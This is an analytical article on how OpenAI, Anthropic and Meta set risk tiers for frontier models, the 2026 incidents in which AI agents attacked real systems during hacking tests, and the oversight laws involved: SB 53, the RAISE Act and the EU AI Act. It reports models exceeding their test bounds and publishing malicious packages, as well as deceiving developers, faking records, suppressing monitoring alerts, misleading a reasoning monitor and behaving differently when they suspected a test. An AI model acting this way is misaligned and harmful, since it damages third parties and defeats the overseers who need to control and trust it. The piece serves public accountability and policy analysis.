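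Still, the company delayed a major release by weeks, and it estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models over hacking concerns.

### Outside testers without a veto

Several outside organizations tested Astra before its release. Irregular tested its hacking ability, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested its knowledge of biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research organization Apollo Research looked for misbehavior by the model. Other companies tried to trick the model or get around its safeguards. AISI is the only government tester the system card describes, although OpenAI had said on August 7 that it would work with "relevant government agencies".

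AISI's results complicate OpenAI's account of how well Astra behaves. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. Sol attacked the target in more than half the runs, and Astra never did. AISI created a similar temptation by simulating a difficult hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident.

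Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its actions across these tests included submitting malicious code to open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers.

All of this took place in a simulation, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in one, so AISI could not say how the model would act in a real network. Even so, a model attacking outsiders during a hacking test is close to what happened in July. Apollo had only three days for its tests. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in at least 41% of samples, so Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way.

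Only Irregular's work is directly relevant to the cybersecurity rating, because the rating depends on what a model can do, not how it tends to behave. No tester, including Irregular, could have overruled OpenAI to raise or lower the rating. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided they were sufficient for release.

The US government had no formal say either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. At the time, the administration was still working out a process for evaluating models before release.

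### Revenue, reorganization and dismissals

OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing Astra. Forlini reported that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a "critical revenue stream". Defensive cybersecurity sales are among the top priorities of Dali Rajic, who recently took charge of revenue at OpenAI. A Critical rating delays those sales and limits who can buy the most powerful version.

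But the rating may also have helped OpenAI sell the model. A company that wants to find security flaws in its own software before attackers do has good reason to want a model that can break into well-protected systems. The research model offered no such sales benefit because OpenAI never meant to release it. Rating it Critical would only have brought new obligations and awkward questions about July. Nothing in the public record shows that these incentives influenced either decision, but someone with no stake in the ratings would not have had them.

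The company also reorganized the staff who do this work. The Financial Times, as relayed by Constantin, reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in late July and divided the team's responsibilities by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the new arrangement amounts to disbanding the team.

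Astra offers some evidence in OpenAI's favor. The company reached its August 6 conclusion about a week after the reported reorganization, so it could evidently still test a model and act on the results. But after an incident, someone has to connect what happened in one part of the company with a tier decision in another. Constantin wrote that no single team now holds the whole picture. If that is right, the reorganization could make this connection harder, even if each specialist team does its work well.

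In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communications with METR, the evaluator that had helped investigate the July intrusion, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

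The public accounts don't settle who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee can mishandle it while doing legitimate safety work. But outside investigators depend heavily on staff who will talk to them. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, outsiders will find it harder to learn about the next incident in time to question a model's tier.

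### The promised rewrite

On August 18, OpenAI promised a new version of its Preparedness Framework but gave no publication date. It said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect the abilities of future models, but it did not mention reassessing a model's tier after an incident. On September 22, it rated two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High without announcing any change to the framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the new version.

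The closest OpenAI has come to a rewrite is a set of safeguards it published on November 18, covering research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

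The automatic stop is a clear improvement on what happened in June, when staff looked into suspicious agent activity and let the evaluation continue. One kind of incident now triggers a safeguard before anyone at OpenAI has to agree that it is serious. But none of the reported measures requires OpenAI to reconsider the model's tier after work stops.

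## Anthropic's precautionary tier and its later incidents

OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a Critical rating. Anthropic had taken the same course in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it was sure the model needed. Anthropic was unsure how much the model could help with weapons, mainly biological ones. But most of the serious incidents it later had to explain involved hacking, for which it had no tier.

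### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it ran all its models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is designed to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

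Under that policy's rule-out standard, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 unless testing showed that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it applied ASL-3, it then had to check that the model didn't need the next level as well.

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, and it released Claude Sonnet 4, which launched alongside Opus 4, under ASL-2. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but that it had ruled out the need for anything stronger. It did not say there which test results had left the doubt or who had signed the decision. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed a TIME report that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build bioweapons.

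Anthropic described the decision as proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, but the rule-out standard required it to do so. Anthropic still deserves credit for writing that rule and following it when an important release was at stake.

The decision required Anthropic to add filters that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons information. The filters used a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It could manage all this partly because it had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards in anticipation of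 future models, although Sonnet 3.7 didn't need them.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet about a week before the release. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few employees able to steal the model added little to it. That may well be right, but a strict rule is less binding if the company can narrow the required safeguards just before it has to apply them.

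The safeguards also had a gap from the first month. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the filters that block biological weapons information to any traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

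### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations' systems. It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the hackers tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology and financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code automated 80–90% of the work, from scouting targets to preparing stolen data for removal.

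Under OpenAI's framework, such heavily automated attacks would at least have been a reason to consider a High rating. Anthropic's policy had formal thresholds only for weapons and for AI research. Anthropic put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation, because it did not yet know where to set the threshold or what safeguards should follow.

The entry described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and gave extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions as one example. The campaign fits that example fairly well, although spying is not obviously destructive. Even a perfect fit would have changed little, because for abilities on this list Anthropic promised only to consult experts, run tests, document notable results and consider limits on access. It did not commit to more because the same abilities help defenders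 and might turn out not to need stronger safeguards.

The policy also did not require Anthropic to retest a model after an incident. It required a full assessment when six months of improvements had accumulated, or when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time, but could have compared the results only with the weapons and AI research thresholds.

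ASL-3 would not have stopped the hackers either. Its filters covered only weapons, and its security controls protected against theft of the model, which the hackers did not need to steal. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse, disrupted the campaign and worked on better ways to detect similar ones, without any decision about the model's tier.

### The policy revision of February 2026

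Anthropic had said it aimed to decide on thresholds for the listed abilities in a future version of the policy. It rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, three months after publishing the espionage case. The latest update of that rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds, none of which concerns hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage, and the other concerns automated research.

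The policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic may think that hacking alone falls short of this threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) understands this argument but finds the omission of hacking odd, and thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice.

The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The old policy required Anthropic to have the specified safeguards in place whatever its competitors did. The new policy recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. For example, it plans to keep ASL-3 safeguards or better for weapons, and to describe its monitoring for misalignment and the level of risk in its Risk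 Reports.

Anthropic still firmly promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which seems the most likely situation.

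Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also found that listing specific controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one of several evenly matched companies may do little for safety. But accepting it also makes a tier decision matter less. Whoever decided that a model had crossed a threshold used to determine whether Anthropic had to add safeguards or stop, and that decision now mostly determines what Anthropic has to explain.

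Mowshowitz objects that the original point of these policies was to agree in advance on what a company would do if something happened. He expects Anthropic and its rivals to rewrite a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that the rules don't cover, and thinks they have mostly decided well so far. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending.

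Anthropic has revised its automated research threshold twice since February, in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once, in May. It called the April changes mostly clarifications and said the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions don't show that Anthropic moved a threshold to keep a particular model from crossing it, but it would be hard for an outsider to tell while the wording is so unsettled.

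The new policy did lead to more published criticism from outside Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from models automating research was very low.

### Real systems attacked during tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. All three were doing capture-the-flag exercises in test environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

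Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and took passwords and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

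Meta had a similar incident. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* in The Information. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said it was the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Outside testing is less of an independent check when several developers rely on the same tester, because one mistake can affect them all.

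The UK's AISI reported another case, in which it had deliberately given models internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

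| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Anthropic incident (Opus 4.6) | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August, after assembling transcripts for METR | After August 31 |
| First three Anthropic incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, starting July 23 | July 30 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and Sol | July 25–28, 2026 | AISI reported it | August 4 |
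| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it | August 5 |

Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, but the earliest of these had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by July 30 had not noticed anything. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the company started looking only because of what had happened at OpenAI. Its routine monitoring was unlikely to catch the incidents because it sampled only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which they occurred, according to ai.rud.is.

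The incidents were weaker evidence of hacking skill than the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's models used an open connection and basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, while OpenAI's agents found new flaws. Even if Anthropic had set a cyber threshold like OpenAI's Critical tier, these incidents alone probably would not have met it. They were much stronger evidence of the models' propensity to take such actions than of their skill.

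Anthropic at first underrated that evidence. On July 30 it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the signs were unambiguous.

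Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which read it and wrongly determined that no real harm was taking place. OpenAI now relies partly on a monitor that reads its agents' reasoning, and that monitor could be misled in the same way.

Anthropic publicly corrected its own account of the July incidents, and it has given METR broader access than OpenAI did, under an extendable eight-week agreement that lets employees share confidential information. But for at least a month, the public had only Anthropic's earlier, more flattering explanation. If a tier decision had depended on that explanation, the first decision would have been based on a mistake.

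### Which ratings changed

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training, then resumed most of this work with a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the training pause lasted several weeks, while OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause.

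Meta does not appear to have revised any tier. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on August 7 to question the company's safeguards, including how it authorizes weaker guardrails during tests.

Anthropic revised two of its risk ratings on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, the AISI case was the main reason, and Anthropic admitted that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic also revised its February assessment of the risk from biological and chemical weapons for the worse because of the missing filters, but still rated it no higher than "low".

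In both cases, an incident led Anthropic to change a rating within weeks or months because the company already had a category for the risk. These ratings describe the danger that remains after safeguards and are not risk tiers. The policy does not require any particular safeguard when a rating goes from "very low" to "low".

Hacking had no rating that an incident could change, even though it was the biggest cause of change in the Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5 because tests before release had shown a large jump in offensive ability. It withheld the model from the general public and gave access by invitation through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. It later released the same model with broader filters as Claude Fable 5. In practice, this was close to how OpenAI treated Astra.

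However, Anthropic chose these restrictions case by case, and its policy does not say what level of hacking ability would make them mandatory or what evidence would justify lifting them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside experts could compare the incident with OpenAI's Critical threshold and ask why the company had not applied it. Nobody could do the same for Mythos 5, because Anthropic's policy has no equivalent tier.

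## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and the laws behind the tiers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a risk tier for hacking. Five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring that tier's requirements. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

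Nolan (2026) reported the Midas Project's accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group said that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have these safeguards. Since January, the California law SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so failing to keep a promise made in one could now violate the law.

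OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards, rather than claiming they were in place. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this ability.

### Two readings of one table

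The disputed text is a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The column on safeguards requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cybersecurity and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in a separate column on the risk itself, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also get past sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's control over every other risk.

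The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because the safeguards column states what OpenAI would do and contains no exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, interpreted the table the same way long before the dispute, though it qualified that reading with "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some merit, though. If only autonomous models pose the risk, it makes sense to require the safeguards only for them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it may require a safeguards report on misalignment when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any category. That rule would add little for cybersecurity if every High model already needed such safeguards. It would still matter in biology, where a High rating does not by itself require them.

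But the framework also allows OpenAI to make this argument in a safeguards report, where "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims it can use to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. OpenAI could have written such a report with its evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and asked the Safety Advisory Group whether the evidence was sufficient. Instead, it used the same claim to argue that it did not need the safeguards.

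An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the advisory group had agreed about the model's autonomy, but the paperwork still matters because OpenAI applied the burden of proof inconsistently. It rated the model High under a rule-out standard, yet gave itself the benefit of the doubt on autonomy, where it admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations" and relied on substitute tests.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. In one of OpenAI's own exercises, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that collected security alerts, and deleted the alerts its attack had set off. But when Irregular gave it a set of challenges that involved planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, it solved none. These results do not show that the model had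 long-range autonomy, but they hardly rule it out.

OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model and thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring only reviewed actions after they had happened, and OpenAI conceded that this did not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal use would require. If the Midas Project was right about the text, OpenAI had more or less admitted that it did not meet the requirement.

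The group also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. That seems right, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI used the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model at issue, to explain what it had meant, and promised to make the framework clearer later.

### What the July intrusion changed

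After the intrusion, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project returned to the argument. He told Nolan that the model behind the attack plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked where its safeguards were.

The intrusion doesn't settle the February dispute, because different models carried it out. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked the autonomy that OpenAI's research model showed in July. But OpenAI can hardly reuse its February argument for models like the research model. That model's agents spent days attacking another company without direction, so a High rating would have required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI could still say that a hacking test is not "large-scale internal deployment", or that it never published a rating for the research model.

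No authority appears to have ruled on the February complaint. The California attorney general's office told Nolan at the time that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### SB 53 and its definition of an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and "comply with" a framework that describes, among other things, their capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them and their response to incidents.

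The company chooses the thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill does not prescribe particular standards for what companies disclose. Johnston described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and said companies must then be honest about the plan and not violate it.

After a "critical safety incident", the developer has 15 days from discovery to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Most of it requires actual harm:

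- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a category that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage

The Hugging Face intrusion did none of this. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July agents might qualify, because they faked records and tried to trick the scoring program, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents mostly exploited software flaws, and that breaking into one company does not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

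A later case looks like a better fit. According to the attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The public cannot easily learn whether OpenAI reported either case to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary with the details anonymized and combined.

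The office must review each report from a developer and may pass it on to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government. SB 53 does not let the office order new tests or a new tier, and it does not require the developer to reassess the model. A developer's framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, but the company decides what that response is.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so the attorney general could have sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex and asked a judge to decide what the table meant. The attorney general could bring a similar case against a company that ignored its own threshold after an incident. SB 53 gives outsiders no other way to contest a tier, and a successful suit would lead to a fine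 without changing the model's tier.

### OpenAI's change of framework in May

That route became harder to use against OpenAI in May 2026, when the company published its Frontier Governance Framework and named that document as its framework under California's SB 53. In February, Nolan had described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under that law, but by July was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

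The new document's Tier 3 for hacking repeats the wording of the Critical threshold almost exactly but omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI instead commits to withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. The document covers OpenAI's released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight.

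So even someone who could prove that the research model met the Critical threshold in July would struggle to enforce the halt under SB 53. A lawyer could point out that OpenAI says the two frameworks together set out its practices, but that argument is weaker than the one the Midas Project had in February, if the law applied to the Preparedness Framework then. OpenAI has a fair reason for keeping the documents separate, since a company may make fewer voluntary promises if each one becomes a legal duty, but the separation probably makes its strictest commitment the hardest to enforce.

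SB 53 does give outsiders another source of information by protecting employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, which is relevant to the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

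### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a much shorter deadline. A large developer will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. A permanent office with some expertise could notice that a company's incidents don't match its tiers, but the act does not let it assign a different tier.

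The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given the state grounds to challenge a release whatever tier the company had chosen. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act closer to SB 53.

### The EU AI Act and Article 90 alerts

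European regulators have more power. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused to.

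The Code also comes closest to requiring a new risk assessment after an incident. Under the Code, a developer must update its report on a model when its reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident. OpenAI has adopted this rule. It also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and says it may run lighter tests if it has reason to think a model's risks have changed. In each case, OpenAI makes the first judgment about whether an update or new testing is needed.

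Under Article 90 of the act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel does not need proof or the developer's consent. Article 90 is therefore the closest thing in current law to an independent trigger, meaning an event or outside finding that starts a reassessment whether or not the developer wants one.

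The Commission decides whether to act on the alert. If it does, it can demand documents and access to the model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. This is the only case in the three laws where an outside body formally classifies a model. Designation would change little for the largest developers, because their leading models are almost certainly in the category already and the act has no higher one. The Commission cannot move a model from High to Critical, because those tiers are OpenAI's own, but it can order safeguards that are just as strict, which may matter more.

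The act has a bigger gap for models that nobody outside the company can use. It mainly covers models on the EU market and excludes research and testing before release. The Commission could examine a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, but probably not the research model that did most of the damage in July. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

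| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Largest fine | What an outsider can do about a tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation | The attorney general can sue a company for not following its framework |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | 72 hours | State office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | The attorney general can seek fines, but nobody can assign a tier |
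| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can evaluate a released model and order safeguards or withdrawal |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the intrusion. On its first page, Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It also cites a law that allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, a legal category that more often covers things like pollution. The first page does not cite SB 53. Bonta argues that how OpenAI develops models endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public.

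An unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another law, so SB 53 may still play a part. But the state would have good reason not to rely on it alone, because SB 53's fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size, while a nuisance claim lets a judge order the company to change what it does. Bonta wants such an order and civil penalties. According to Boone, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

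In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and of continuing its tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state mainly alleges there that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control, but deliberately removed protections during training and experiments and then missed signs that agents had escaped. It does not name the Preparedness Framework in those paragraphs or argue that any model belonged in a higher tier.

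This is probably the better legal strategy. The state can use the intrusion itself as evidence that OpenAI misled people about its sandboxes, whereas proving that the research model was Critical would mean persuading a judge how to interpret words such as "many" and "novel", which OpenAI wrote and never defined. But the state could win on the sandbox claim without a ruling on whether the model was Critical.

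OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. He has a point about other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into real companies' systems during tests, but none of those incidents involved hundreds of agents working together for days. And if OpenAI made misleading promises about the problem, the fact that other labs share it is not much of a defense.

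The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting the evidence needed for a tier decision.

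In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the intrusion until it could show they were under control. Their letter is not legally binding, but a court could order a similar halt in the California case. If that case reaches discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other, California could request whatever the Safety Advisory Group wrote about the research model's tier before any ruling is made.

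## How a suspected side effect becomes a warning or a withdrawal

California may learn only through its lawsuit whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group ever discussed the research model's tier. With a prescription drug, anyone can phone the FDA with evidence, and the FDA can change the drug's label over the maker's objections. Each action the FDA takes requires different evidence, and only some steps have deadlines.

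### From one report to a safety signal

Suppose a man develops liver failure three weeks after he starts taking a new drug. He, his family or his doctor can report it to the drug's maker or to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the collection of rules issued by US agencies, requires the label to give contact details for both. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but the maker must pass the reports it receives to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and is not already on the label.

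The report goes into the FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a database the agency launched in March 2026. AEMS replaced separate systems for drugs, vaccines and animal products, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that its earlier systems were "outdated and fragmented" and had "created blind spots".

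One report proves very little, because the man may have had hepatitis before he took the drug, or another medicine may have damaged his liver. The report only records that somebody suspected the drug, so FDA analysts look for the same suspicion in many reports. When they find a pattern that deserves investigation, they log it as a potential safety signal. Signals can also come from clinical trials, medical journals and the safety reports that drug makers regularly file.

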